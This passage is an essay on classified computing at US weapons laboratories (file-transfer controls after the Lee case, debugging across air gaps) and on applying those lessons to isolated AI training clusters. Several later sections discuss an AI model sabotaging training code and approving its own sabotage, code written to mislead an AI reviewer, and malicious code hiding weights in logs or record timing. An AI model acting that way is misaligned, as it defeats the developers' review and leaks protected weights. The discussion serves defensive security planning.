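- Staff could no longer move information from the classified to the unclassified side within a work area. Hardware barriers, including tamper-proof seals over hard drives, enforced this.
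- Two people had to authorise the transfer of an unclassified file from a classified computer.
- Stricter need-to-know controls limited which employees could see classified information, and automated monitoring enforced them.
- By the end of April, each laboratory had to have programs that scanned unclassified files and outgoing email for classified content.

The Los Angeles Times' *Energy Dept. to Tighten Nuclear Labs' Security* describes a later plan for random audits of computers and better barriers against removable storage. Richardson also ordered two further stand-downs that summer, including two days of security training at the three laboratories in June, according to a department announcement republished by the scientists' organisation FAS (1999).

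The tightening had drawbacks. A Livermore group leader told Daukantas that stand-downs, low morale and delays in issuing clearances and classified accounts were making it harder to recruit and keep staff. He had recently lost five people, one of whom had waited 13 months for a clearance. Another Livermore manager said the complaints he heard were about a perceived lack of trust, and that scientists could still do their jobs.

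Some of the new rules may not have lasted. In January 2001, just before leaving office, Richardson suspended a set of new security policies until officials and laboratory managers could review them. The policies included tighter computer security, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Security at Nuclear Labs Eased in Clinton's Last Days*.

### Livermore's slower return

Classified computing resumed after two weeks, but outward transfers at Livermore seem to have taken much longer. According to Livermore Computing's transfer manual, each directorate (a main division of the laboratory) would get outward service back once it had refilled its pool of classifiers and revised its transfer policy.

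This edition of the manual is from 9 August 2006, but the passage may be several years older. According to the revision log, Livermore Computing added a section on outward transfers on 5 June 2000, almost 14 months after Richardson lifted the suspension. The manual doesn't mention the suspension, so the timing is the only evidence that the two are connected.

The log and the manual's text show how Livermore tightened its outward transfers:

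| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| By June 2000 | Livermore had suspended two of its four user categories, one for administrative information and one for "designated unclassified subject areas" |
| November 2000 | The manual warned that some files might need two reviews |
| May 2001 | Classifiers got instructions for MOLE, a program for reading text files |
| October 2005 | Users had to renew their outward accounts every year |

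Livermore also abolished "permits", which had eased the review of some files. Before these changes, some users could presumably send files out with less checking.

A line in a text file can end without moving down, so an ordinary display writes the next line on top of it. Two classifiers could both miss the hidden line. MOLE displays such lines, counts them and sounds a bell.

### Which changes fixed the fault

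Two-person authorisation is the most direct remedy, because a user can no longer approve his own transfer. Even a fairly poor reviewer would probably have recognised at least one of Lee's 19 archives as classified. If Lee had submitted them separately, and the reviewer had an independent 20% chance of recognising each one, all 19 would have passed only 1.4% of the time (0.8^19). However, a reviewer who trusted Lee and signed without reading would have passed every one.

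A two-person rule also has to ensure that a second person actually takes part. According to testimony that Daté reports, the colleague whose tape drive Lee used had left Lee a piece of paper with his login name and password. If a transfer had needed only two logins, Lee could have entered both himself. A laboratory should therefore require something harder to lend, such as a personal token, and have the reviewer record what they read.

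The hardware barriers matter because a two-person rule works only if users can't go around it. Los Alamos closed one route when it split the file store in 1995, but by 1997 the lab allowed staff to attach tape drives directly to classified machines. Reno and Freeh report that Lee made a tenth tape this way that year without moving anything through the green partition, so a review of transfers between partitions would not have caught it.

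Automated scans work only after a file has reached the unclassified side, but they could have shortened the five years the archives stayed there. A scan for classification markings wouldn't find a file whose markings someone had removed. A scan for exact copies of known classified files would miss an altered copy, or one inside an archive unless the scanner unpacked it. The scanner may also need a list of secret terms or values to search for, and that list could be too sensitive to keep on an unclassified computer.

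Stricter need-to-know controls would have reduced the damage without fixing the transfer rule. Lee wasn't working directly on much of the data he collected, so he could probably have done his job with access to less of it. Even a good access rule fails if staff don't tell each other about changes. When Lee lost his access to X Division in December 1998, nobody told the computer help desk, which reactivated his account in January. He then used the account to delete files.

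The department's own inspectors found clear but incomplete progress by October 1999. Glenn Podonsky, who led them, told the House Commerce Committee that Los Alamos was rated satisfactory, while Livermore and Sandia were rated marginal. He considered the classified computers at Los Alamos adequately protected. The main remaining weakness there was that an insider could exploit faults in the unclassified network.

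### The missing hard drives

About a year after these reforms, two hard drives containing nuclear weapons information disappeared from a vault at Los Alamos. They belonged to a team that responds to nuclear emergencies. *Intelligence* (2000), on the military news site StrategyPage, reports that 26 employees could enter the vault without an escort. The team apparently knew about the loss before an evacuation closed the laboratory from about 8 to 22 May, but didn't report it until 31 May.

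The drives later turned up behind a photocopier near the vault. The FBI believed that one or more scientists had taken them out. Richardson told a Senate committee in June that there was no evidence of espionage, according to Nextgov's *DOE ignored year-old security report* (2000).

Two-person authorisation of file transfers could not have prevented this, because whoever took the drives carried them out of the vault without transferring a file. There was nothing for a classifier to review or a server to record. Preventing this takes different controls, such as a signed record each time someone removes a drive and frequent counts by someone who doesn't use the drives.

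Richardson announced at the same hearing that the department would encrypt classified information on computer drives from then on. Encryption would stop a stranger who found a drive behind a photocopier from reading it, unless the key was with it, but would do much less against a team member who already had the key.

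## Testing and debugging across the boundary

Code can pass every test on the unclassified side and still fail on the classified side. The strength model's copper test gave the same answer on both sides, but the model's first run with a weapon deck stopped early. Somebody then has to find a fault that uncleared programmers can't observe directly.

### Narrowing down the cause

The programmer can narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time on the classified side. She needs no review as long as the results stay there.

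| Result on the classified side | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The copper test fails | The transfer, the build or the machine |
| The copper test passes, but the weapon deck fails even with copper constants | The base, under conditions that the copper test doesn't reach |
| The weapon deck fails only with plutonium constants | The constants, or conditions that only plutonium reaches |

Her error message, "Yield stress below zero", is another clue. In one simple model, the yield stress *Y* falls in a straight line from *Y*₀ at room temperature *T*₀ to zero at the melting point *T*ₘ:

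*Y* = *Y*₀ × (*T*ₘ − *T*) / (*T*ₘ − *T*₀)

Copper melts at about 1,358 kelvin. If the code applies this equation to copper at 1,500 kelvin, with a room temperature of 300 kelvin, it gets a yield stress of about −0.13 *Y*₀. It then multiplies the metal's stress by this negative number, which reverses the direction of the stress. The correction is simple once somebody has worked out that melting is the problem.

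### Where to debug

A cleared developer can use a debugger on the classified side to pause the code at a chosen line and display its variables. She would see at once that the temperature was above the melting point. This is the best choice when the fault is in the classified extension or data, or when nobody can guess what triggers it. But the person who knows the code best may not have a clearance.

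Livermore had this problem in the 1990s with the Meiko CS-2, a parallel computer from a British-owned company. *Reflections on Notable Events in High Performance Computing at LLNL Since 1995*, by McCoy, Clouse and Neely, reports that the machine's vector processors were very slow at collecting data scattered through memory. The weapon divisions were anxious to start using the machine, so the laboratory moved it to the classified side before discovering the fault. Most of Meiko's engineers were UK citizens, so they needed escorts on the classified computer floor.

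A developer who finds a fault in the base and retypes the correction on the unclassified side carries information across the boundary in her head. A correction that sets the stress to zero above the melting point should be harmless, because it is textbook physics. If the correction depends on something she saw in a weapon run, she should ask a classifier before retyping it.

The team can instead try to reproduce the fault on the unclassified side with a stand-in problem. This works well when the fault is in the base and someone has an idea of its cause. Here, a programmer could simulate a copper cylinder hitting the wall fast enough to melt. Uncleared colleagues could then help and repeat the run as often as they liked. However, the stand-in might produce the same error message for a different reason, so someone still has to rerun the weapon deck after the correction.

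If the people outside can't guess the cause of a fault, they need an error report that classifiers have reviewed and released. *How Developers Choose Debugging Strategies for Challenging Web Application Defects* (2025) observes that web developers with limited access may rely on logs and monitoring tools to infer a fault's cause. A programmer outside a classified network has less information, because classifiers will remove much of the log. If classifiers passed it, a message such as "temperature above melting point" would have shown the programmers what to fix without revealing the temperature or the material.

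Combining these methods often takes the least work. Developers can release one short report, find the fault with a stand-in, and check the correction on the classified side.

### Matching machines

The more alike the classified and unclassified systems are, the fewer faults appear only on the classified side. McCoy and colleagues describe Livermore's two environments as "almost identical today", with similar computers, tools and ways of programming. They say this similarity lets Livermore run two large environments with about as many staff as other major sites need for one.

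Livermore has bought machines in pairs since the 1990s. IBM delivered the classified part of Blue Pacific, with 1,464 four-processor nodes, along with a separate unclassified system of 352 four-processor nodes. Livermore's current classified flagship, El Capitan, has an unclassified counterpart called Tuolumne, and ServeTheHome's *They Let Me Bring a Camera Into a Top Classified US Supercomputer* shows the two machines next to each other.

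A laboratory can also start a machine on the unclassified side and move it later. In 2012, Livermore set up its supercomputer Sequoia on the unclassified side, along with Vulcan, a smaller machine of the same type. Scientists used both for unclassified problems, including a simulation of the human heart. By April 2013, according to R&D World, Sequoia had moved to classified work, while Vulcan remained in unclassified research. Starting on the unclassified side presumably made early faults easier for the manufacturer's engineers to deal with than they had been on the Meiko. However, the laboratory has to be sure the machine is ready before moving it, because McCoy and colleagues note that rules now largely prohibit returning a classified system to unclassified use.

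A smaller twin can't reproduce every fault. Vulcan had four rows of equipment and Sequoia had 16, so a fault that appeared only in jobs using more than a quarter of Sequoia would never have appeared on Vulcan.

### Matching software

Two identical machines can still give different results if they have different compilers or libraries. Sandia had tried several times to give its code teams a common environment before the effort that Strack and Warnock described in 2023. The 31 teams had more than 200 developers, and some of their build systems dated from before 1995. The new environment offered 34 products across Sandia's open, secure and classified networks:

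- Five compilers.
- Two versions of MPI, the standard software for passing messages between processors.
- 13 outside libraries.
- 14 debuggers, profilers (which measure where a program spends its time) and other tools.

Five compilers and two versions of MPI, on three networks, make 30 combinations to test, before counting different types of processor. So a team that wants to avoid surprises should use the same few combinations on both the unclassified and classified computers.

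The choice of MPI version can affect whether a code runs correctly, as happened in an unclassified project at Sandia. *Supporting Hydra at SNL* (Lawson, Beckwith and Heer, 2022) describes preparing Sandia's computers for Hydra, a Livermore code that simulates matter at very high energy density. Sandia's administrators supported a version called Open MPI on all their large machines, but it introduced bugs when Hydra ran, so Lawson's team built and maintained another version, MVAPICH2, for Hydra.

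The team also had to check Hydra's supporting software without seeing Hydra's source code. They picked two representative packages, MFEM and the equation solver Hypre, and ran public tests on them. Uncleared programmers could use the same method to check the libraries a classified code depends on, but it wouldn't reveal a mistake in how the classified code uses them.

Sandia National Laboratories' *Code Release Highlights* (2025) reports that version 5.24 of the SIERRA codes, from spring 2025, was the first to officially support Nvidia's Hopper graphics processors. Sandia delivered it on a matched pair of machines, Hops on the unclassified Sandia Restricted Network and Cascade on the Sandia Classified Network. Programmers can therefore look for faults specific to Hopper processors on Hops, without a weapon deck. The networks didn't match completely, because a new web interface to stored simulation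 data was available on the unclassified one but still only planned for the classified one.

### Automatic tests on each side

Livermore has a separate GitLab server in the Collaboration Zone, the Restricted Zone and the Secure Computing Facility. Each server can build and test code automatically whenever it changes, a practice called continuous integration. O'Neill (2023), in *Introduction to Livermore Computing GitLab*, explains how it works:

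1. The team adds a file to its repository that lists the tests and the machines to run them on.
2. When a programmer uploads a change, GitLab passes the tests to a program called a runner on each of those machines.
3. The runner carries out the tests under the programmer's own account. If the programmer has no account on a machine, the test there fails.
4. If the tests pass, designated colleagues can approve the change, and GitLab merges it into the main version.

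The list of tests is part of the repository, so it can cross the one-way link with the code. The classified server can then run the same tests once the team adds the names of the classified machines. Tests can fail for reasons unrelated to classification. O'Neill warns that an automatic job may start with different settings from an ordinary login, so commands that work by hand can fail in GitLab.

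A large code needs a way to choose which tests to run. In 2022, the SIERRA codes had about 20,000 regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. *Multi-repository changeset testing with GitLab and Jenkins* (Mosby, 2022) reports that about 50 active developers merged around 20 changes a day. Sandia built a database of which tests use which source files, so that a small change triggered only the relevant tests. Developers got results in about two hours on average.

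A test database on the unclassified side can't include classified tests, so a change to the base that breaks only the classified extension will still pass every unclassified test. The team should run its classified tests whenever a new version of the base arrives, rather than wait for a designer to find the fault in a weapon calculation.

Most of those test results will have to stay on the classified side. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory says its shared testing tool runs tens of thousands of tests every day. If even a small share of them run on classified machines, classification reviewers couldn't check every result. It makes more sense for cleared staff to sort the failures and submit reports only on those that outside programmers need to fix.

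### Test runners that connect the laboratories

A programmer at one of the three laboratories can now start tests on another laboratory's supercomputers. Consolati (2023) explains in *Remote Computing Enablement* that the programmer uses only their own laboratory's GitLab server but still needs an account on the remote machine. The service started in May 2023 on the restricted unclassified networks only, and Livermore Computing listed a classified version among its future plans.

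That version now exists. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *RCE Cross-Site CI Runner Deployment Status* lists runners on six restricted unclassified machines and three classified ones:

| Classified machine | Location | Laboratories that can send tests to it |
|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Livermore | Los Alamos and Sandia |
| Sierra | Livermore | Los Alamos and Sandia |
| Crossroads | Los Alamos | Livermore and Sandia |

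These runners connect classified networks only to each other. A cleared programmer on Sandia's classified network can test a change on El Capitan, but a programmer on an unclassified network can't, and the runners don't send results to unclassified networks. A poster from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory also shows separate classified and unclassified networks between the laboratories, each running at 100 gigabits a second.

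The project took a lot of administrative work, even though the runners don't cross the boundary. Kitware, a software company, has worked on it since 2021. Kitware's *Upstream to GitLab* mentions several security agreements and many policy changes. Each runner identifies itself to the server with a token, and the company also changed GitLab so that administrators could limit a token's lifetime, and therefore how long a thief could use it.

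Cleared staff can also debug remotely. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Remote Computing Enablement and You*, the classified network between the laboratories carries remote logins and graphical debuggers, although its equipment needed upgrading to make remote work faster. If the only cleared expert on a routine works at Sandia, they can investigate a failure on El Capitan without travelling to Livermore or sending anything to the unclassified side.

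### What each crossing costs

The cost of crossing the boundary depends mainly on how often the programmers need a reviewed report. Suppose the team needs ten rounds, each consisting of one change and one run. The calculation below makes these assumptions:

- **Inward transfer:** 15 minutes, the upper end of Livermore's typical time.
- **Run:** 2 hours, the average time for Sandia's automatic tests. Many weapon calculations take far longer.
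- **Review:** 8 working hours. This is a guess, because Livermore gives no figure.
- **Outward transfer:** 1.5 hours, the middle of Livermore's range.

| Method | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers outside get a reviewed report after every run | 10 × (0.25 + 2 + 8 + 1.5) | 117.5 hours |
| Programmers outside get a report on the first and last runs, and use a stand-in for the other eight | 2 × 11.75 + 8 × 2 | 39.5 hours |
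| A cleared developer debugs inside, and each correction comes in from outside | 10 × (0.25 + 2) | 22.5 hours |

In eight-hour days, the first method takes nearly three working weeks and the last takes less than three days. Reviews account for 80 hours of the 95-hour difference, so faster reviews would help much more than a faster tape service. If each review took one hour, the first method would take 47.5 hours.

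Debugging inside probably has a larger advantage than the table shows, because a debugger gives the developer far more information than a short error report, so the developer may need fewer rounds. The stand-in method saves time only if the stand-in reproduces the right fault. If it doesn't, the team has wasted eight runs and has to ask for another report.

Crossing delays take up a smaller share of the total time when runs are longer. If each run took 48 hours, the first method would take 577.5 hours and debugging inside would take 482.5. The difference would still be 95 hours, but the first method would take only 1.2 times as long as debugging inside, compared with 5.2 times for two-hour runs. Crossing delays therefore slow work most, in relative terms, when programmers make many small changes and test each one quickly.

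### When reports queue for review

A review may take a classifier only a few minutes of reading, but the file has to wait its turn. The simplest queueing formula gives the average time from submission to decision:

*W* = 1 / (*μ* − *λ*)

Here, *μ* is the number of files the classifiers can review in an hour, and *λ* is the average number that users submit in an hour. The formula assumes that files arrive at random, that review times vary randomly, and that the classifiers take files from one queue in order of arrival. If two classifiers read every file together, they count as one reviewer.

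Suppose the classifiers can review four files an hour, so each review takes 15 minutes on average:

| Requests per hour | Average time, including the review |
|---|---|
| 2 | 30 minutes |
| 3 | 1 hour |
| 3.5 | 2 hours |
| 3.8 | 5 hours |

Increasing requests by about 27%, from 3 to 3.8 an hour, makes the average time five times as long. If requests reach four an hour, the queue keeps growing. The guess of eight hours in the previous calculation corresponds to 3.875 requests an hour, so it could be realistic even if each review took only 15 minutes, because requests would spend almost all of the eight hours waiting.

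Keeping classifiers busy nearly all the time causes long delays, even if it looks efficient. To shorten these delays, a laboratory can train more classifiers, or programmers can submit fewer files. For example, a programmer who finds the same fault in five runs could write one short report instead of submitting five error messages. Combining unrelated reports helps less, because the classifiers still have to read them all.

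Sharing classifiers between groups also shortens the delay. Suppose two groups each have one pair of classifiers and each submit 3.8 files an hour, so files take 5 hours on average. If both pairs worked from one shared queue, the average would fall to about 2.6 hours. But Livermore requires classifiers to understand the work of every user in their pool, so only groups that do similar work can share them.

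These figures are all calculations. No laboratory or audit report appears to have published measurements of how long files wait for outward review or how much time programmers lose to crossings. In a 2012 survey presented by Rogers and colleagues (2016), users of Sandia's classified network rated its performance and availability, but those ratings don't show how long files waited to leave. Woepse and Wong (2018) considered isolation's effect on productivity a neglected subject and wanted to start measuring it. Their paper, *Software development challenges with air-gap isolation*, surveyed developers who worked on isolated computers at Analytical Graphics, a commercial software company.

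According to Mosby's figures for ordinary development, changes to the SIERRA codes took an average of two days to get from a merge request to the main version. Under the assumptions above, a single reviewed error report would add 9.5 hours to that, or more than one working day.

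## Writing training code outside an isolated AI cluster

An AI developer that keeps its model weights on an isolated cluster would face similar delays. Training code is the software that feeds data to a model and adjusts its weights, and each new version has to get into the cluster before it can run. When a run fails, programmers outside can't directly look at what happened. Published advice on isolated training covers what may enter the cluster in much more detail than how programmers would do their daily work.

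### What the published recommendations require

The usual terms come from *Securing AI Model Weights*, in which RAND (2024), a US research organisation, defined five security levels after interviewing 32 experts. They run from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which might stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable governments. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The upper three have rules for code that can reach the weights:

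| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rules for code |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Two people approve each change to sensitive code, and code that reads the weights uses as little outside software as possible |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Changes to the code that controls access to the weights wait at least 24 hours for approval, and only approved applications may run |
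| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Software comes only from the developer itself or an extremely reliable source, and nobody connects outside devices, even to debug an urgent fault |

RAND offers several ways to work with the weights at SL3. In one, up to 100 authorised users could upload any code and data to a server that holds the weights, but the server limits how much they can take out. This resembles Livermore's arrangement, where files go in easily but come out slowly.

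At SL4, every connection to the weights must pass through simple hardware that accepts only a few kinds of request, such as running the model or, if necessary, training it. It is unclear how new training code would get in through this hardware. RAND also expects popular machine-learning platforms to fail a strict SL4 review because they depend on so many other packages. Securing them or writing a replacement would take a great deal of work.

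RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. Its members include security engineers from those companies. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), places one isolated network inside another. The outer network, called the SL5 Network, is for research and has no connection to the outside world. Inside it are "Weight Enclaves", which store the model weights and run the training.

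Code has to meet different rules at each boundary:

- **From the outside world to the SL5 Network:** All incoming data, including code, waits in a physically separate staging area until automatic screening clears it. People review what the screening flags, either all of it or a sample.
- **From the SL5 Network to an enclave:** Only tested and cryptographically signed code may enter, and the AI processors check the signature before they run it. Nobody may write code interactively inside an enclave.

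Under this plan, programmers would apparently write most training code on the SL5 Network, behind the first boundary. This is closer to writing everything on the classified side than to Livermore's practice, and it has the same drawback. Every room with access to the network must be a secure facility with two authorised people present at all times, and only people who have passed the strictest of five levels of vetting may enter unescorted. A developer that wants a wider group to write its training code must let them work outside the network and bring their code in through the staging area.

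Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge several gaps. They consider the best available screening too weak to stop sophisticated attackers, who might, for example, write code that misleads an AI reviewer. Current AI processors also can't prevent an intruder from combining individually authorised operations to leak the weights. The draft counts an AI model that sabotages research as a threat, but it has no measures aimed specifically at one.

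Debugging is another difficulty. In the earlier comparison for a weapons code, the fastest method was for a cleared developer to debug on the classified side. The ban on interactive coding presumably covers any debugger that can run commands, which would rule this out. The ban could exempt a debugger that only displays variables, but its user would still see whatever those variables contain.

### An adapted procedure

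Suppose a team outside the cluster wants to change how its training code sets the learning rate, which controls how far each step of training adjusts the weights. The new code lowers the rate as the model sees more tokens (words or pieces of words). The laboratories' practice suggests this procedure:

1. The programmers write the change on ordinary computers and test it by training a small stand-in model.
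2. They freeze a release, a complete copy of the code that nobody edits afterwards.
3. They record the exact version and checksum of every library the release needs, and pack the libraries with it.
4. A second person, who didn't write the change, reads it and signs the archive.
5. The team sends the archive into the cluster over a one-way link.
6. Staff inside check the signature and the list of files, then build the program from source.
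7. They run a short trial and, if it succeeds, start the full job.

The laboratories' experience supports some of these steps much better than others:

| Step | Laboratory practice | What is inference |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-in model | The Crestone team tested SAGE and RAGE on unclassified problems | That a small model exposes the faults of a large one |
| Frozen release | Sandia's Autodiode copied whole projects, and nobody could edit the copies | That a few approved releases are enough, since Autodiode sent a copy after every change |
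| Recorded libraries | Spack mirrors do this for isolated machines | That it works for AI software, some of which suppliers provide only in compiled form |
| Second approval | Very little, because Livermore requires no reviewer for files going in | Nearly all of it, though RAND and the SL5 draft recommend similar checks |
| One-way link | Livermore uses one routinely | That AI teams can work without an automatic reply |
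| Build inside | Spack can build from a mirror without internet access | That staff inside can repair a failed build without its authors |
| Short trial | Livermore's classified GitLab server can run automatic tests | How long the trial should be and what it should include |

The second approval has the weakest support. Livermore once required two people to perform and witness each inward tape transfer, but that rule covered how the tape was handled, not the quality of the code. An AI developer still has good reason to add a reviewer, because code inside the cluster can read the weights, and a malicious program might hide parts of them in the logs that the team needs every day.

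The reviewer should sign the exact archive they read. Changing a single byte afterwards would invalidate the signature, so nobody could swap the archive unnoticed. The reviewer's signing key should be on a device that the programmer can't use. Otherwise the programmer could supply both approvals, as Lee could have done with his colleague's password.

The frozen release should also go through the usual software checks, such as comparing each library's release archive with its public repository. These checks are easier to do outside the cluster, where the repositories are available.

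### Faults that appear only at full scale

The new learning-rate code mistakenly counts tokens in a 32-bit integer, which can't go above 2,147,483,647. The stand-in model uses 65,536 tokens per step, so a test of 10,000 steps reaches about 655 million tokens and passes. The full job uses 4,194,304 tokens per step. At step 512, the count exceeds the limit and becomes a large negative number, and the code calculates a meaningless learning rate.

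A trial of 100 steps inside the cluster would also pass, while one of 600 steps would expose the fault. The programmers could have found it with less computing by starting the counter at 2.1 billion in their outside test, which would then have failed after 725 steps. So a good stand-in test should begin some runs with the values the code will reach weeks into the real job.

Hardware failures cause a similar problem. Suppose each AI processor fails once every five years on average. A test machine with 16 processors would have a failure about every 114 days, so programmers outside would rarely see their code recover from one. A cluster with 16,384 processors would have a failure about every 2.7 hours, so a one-hour trial on the whole cluster would have only about a 31% chance of including a failure. It therefore makes sense to stop a processor deliberately in both the outside test and the trial.

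The laboratories also have faults that appear only in their largest jobs. But an AI developer can make more realistic stand-ins than they can, by training a smaller model with the real code and data, unless those are secret themselves. The main limit is cost, at least until the smaller model is capable enough that its own weights need protection.

### Code written by AI

Training code probably changes more often than weapons code, but the difference may be smaller than it seems, because Sandia's SIERRA codes get about 20 changes a day. The bigger difference now is who writes the changes. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

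That figure is a share, so it doesn't show how much more code there is to review. Suppose people on a team write 20 changes a day and a second person needs 15 minutes to review each, for a total of 5 hours. If AI writes 80% of those 20 changes instead, review still takes 5 hours. But if people keep writing 20 changes and AI adds 80 more, AI's share is also 80%, and review takes 25 hours, more than three people can do in a working day.

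Sending fewer, larger releases doesn't reduce the review work much, because somebody still has to read the changes. It helps only when later changes replace earlier ones, so that the reviewer can skip the versions in between.

The SL5 draft reduces the review load by requiring complete testing and signing only for enclave code. AI models can write and run experiments in confined environments on the SL5 Network, away from the weights, without a full human review. This seems sensible, because most experiments fail or produce nothing useful, and there is little benefit in carefully reviewing code that nobody will use again.

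A developer could also make routine changes possible without new code. For example, the training program could read its batch size and learning rate from a settings file, and the cluster could accept a new one after a quick check. The format should allow only numbers within fixed ranges and names from a fixed list. A settings file that can contain commands, as Livermore's input decks can, would be no safer than a program. Even a file of plain numbers could ruin a run, but it would be much harder to use for stealing weights.

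AI could also do some of the reviewing. But if the same model writes and reviews the code, the second approval isn't really independent. The model might miss its own mistakes, and if it deliberately sabotaged the code, it might also approve it. A different company's model would be a better reviewer, but people should still read the parts of the code that handle the weights or write anything that leaves the cluster.

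RAND recommends the 24-hour wait so that an intruder who controls several employees' computers can't propose and approve a malicious change overnight. The wait is useful here too, because AI agents also work overnight. It applies to the code that controls access to the weights. That code should rarely change, so the wait need not delay every release of the training code.

### Valuable methods in the code

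Isolating the weights doesn't protect secrets in the training code. A developer may have found a better way to adjust weights or choose data, and a competitor with enough computing power could use that method to train its own model.

RAND left these algorithmic secrets out of its 2024 recommendations and covered them later in a separate report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. In it, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that the secrets can't be isolated like a single file because they are spread across source code, documents, messages and people's memories. A few lines of code or a short conversation can reveal one. A 20-line method would fit in less than 2 kilobytes, so an outflow limit designed to protect terabytes of weights would hardly slow its transfer.

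Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 kinds of attack and propose five security levels for methods, separate from the levels for weights. They mainly recommend compartmentalising, so that few people or systems have a complete method. At the two highest levels, this could require isolated facilities and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication.

The weapons laboratories keep their sensitive physics on the classified side, and a developer could try the same split. It would write the ordinary training program outside the cluster as the base, and add the secret methods as an extension that exists only inside. This works for a secret that is mostly data. For example, the proportions of web pages, books and computer code in the training data could be a short table that never leaves the cluster.

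The adapted procedure works much less well for a new training method. Researchers usually find one by trying many versions on small models, which they would do outside the isolated cluster. By the time they know the method is valuable, it is already in the outside repository, its backups and probably several people's messages. Moving the final version inside wouldn't remove those copies. The laboratories can often tell in advance that a subject is sensitive, because classification guides list the topics, but AI researchers often can't know which of 50 experiments will matter.

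Secrecy also makes review harder. If only four people know a method and two of them wrote the code, that leaves two to approve it. Adding reviewers improves the chance of catching a malicious change, but it also increases the number of people who could leak the method.

The SL5 draft counts valuable research and software, along with the weights, among the things to protect, which is a good reason to put research on the isolated SL5 Network. A developer that leaves its programmers outside that network is choosing to protect the weights better than the methods. This is reasonable if it mainly worries that a thief could immediately use a dangerous model, since a thief with only the methods would still need the data and a large amount of computing power. It is much less reasonable if the main worry is a well-funded competitor.

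### OpenAI's models at Los Alamos

One AI company has already let its models run on a weapons laboratory's classified network. *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (Axios, 2025) reported in January that OpenAI and Microsoft would install o1, or another of OpenAI's reasoning models, on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The laboratory planned to move Venado to a classified network where researchers from all three weapons laboratories could use it. By 28 August, the move was complete and Venado was running a newer model, o3, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) and an NNSA (2025) announcement that day.

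A computer can't run a model without its weights, so OpenAI's weights must have gone into the classified network, either with the machine or afterwards. Scientists there can presumably ask the model about classified work without sending their questions to OpenAI. The isolation also helps protect the weights from thieves outside the network.

Moving a model onto a classified computer is simple, though the files are large. RAND reported in 2024 that some leading models took up a terabyte or more. At Livermore, a model that size would fill the fast route's entire capacity, so a user would probably send it by tape. Moving weights out would be much harder, because Livermore refuses outgoing binary files. If a laboratory trained a model further on weapon data, the new weights might contain Restricted Data, and a classification reviewer couldn't find it by reading billions of numbers.

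The installation shows that an AI company and a weapons laboratory can agree on such an arrangement, but it is weak evidence that isolated training would work. Los Alamos is running a finished model, which may need replacing only a few times a year. A team still developing its training code might need several transfers a week. It would also have to diagnose failed training runs from outside, which is harder than diagnosing a finished model that won't start.

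### Security against speed

The case for isolation depends on what the developer expects to lose. Thiergart and colleagues designed their draft for an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. A developer facing such an attacker should assume the attacker will eventually get into its ordinary network. Isolation leaves far fewer ways to reach the weights from there, and a controlled procedure for incoming code makes one of the remaining ways harder to use.

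The main objection is that the delays could make a developer lose its lead over competitors. Suppose the lead is 90 days, and approving, sending, building and trying each release takes one day longer than on an ordinary network. If ten releases a year hold up the main training run, the developer loses 10 days a year. Suppose also that a theft would let a competitor make up the whole 90 days. Judged only by its effect on the lead, isolation is then worthwhile if it reduces the yearly chance of theft by more than about 11 percentage points (10/90). With 40 such releases, the threshold rises to about 44 percentage points, which is a lot to expect from any security measure.

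The real loss could be smaller, because programmers can work on the next release while the last one is waiting. It could also be larger, if a fault inside the cluster takes weeks to find. The benefit is just as uncertain. RAND's experts argued most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would greatly reduce productivity. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others claimed that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

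The calculation also covers only the developer's interests. If thieves used a stolen model to attack hospitals or power grids, the victims would have gained nothing from the developer's lead. A developer that considers only its own position will probably choose less isolation than the public would want. A rule for all developers in a country would reduce this problem because none would fall behind the others by following it, although developers in other countries could still gain. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, who also worked on RAND's 2024 report, proposes a national effort to reach SL5.

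The SL5 Task Force wants companies to prepare early enough that they could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, rather than accept all the delays now. This is a sensible compromise for buildings and processors, which take years to design. But a procedure for moving code in also depends on practice. A team that has never built its software without the internet will probably discover missing libraries and failed downloads during the switch, when it has little time to fix them. It could find these problems earlier by taking one real release through all seven steps every few months, using a small isolated cluster and a model that isn't worth stealing.

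## Deciding what may leave a cluster that holds model weights

Once a training run has started inside an isolated cluster, the programmers outside need to know whether it is working. Every report they receive is an outward transfer and could carry some of the weights. To address this risk, a weapons laboratory has human classifiers read each file. An AI developer can also cap the amount of data that leaves. Because the weights are so large, a cap will slow a theft even if nobody notices the theft.

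### Sorting the outputs

Suppose a cluster of 16,384 processors completes one training step every 4 seconds. The programmers would want roughly these outputs (the sizes are estimates):

| Output | Size | How soon they need it | Can a person review it? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss curve and other measurements | 2 MB a day | Minutes | Only for plausibility | Release automatically in a fixed format |
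| Evaluation scores | A few kilobytes per round of tests | Days | Only for plausibility | Release automatically in a fixed format |
| Error logs | Up to 82 MB per crash | Minutes to hours | Yes, once shortened | Release standard codes automatically; people read the rest |
| Sample outputs | 1 MB for 500 answers | Days | Partly | People read a small selection |
| Performance traces | Over 1 TB for one step | Days | No | Refuse, and send a short text summary |
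| Finished models | 0.5 to 2 TB | Weeks | No | Move only by a separate authorised procedure |

The loss measures how badly the model predicts its training data, so it should fall during training. For each step, the cluster might send the loss and 19 other measurements, each with four digits and in a set order. A separate machine, the gate, would round the numbers, reject any outside an agreed range and send one record every 4 seconds. This fixed schedule would prevent malicious code from hiding a message in the timing of the records. The training code must not be able to change the gate's software.

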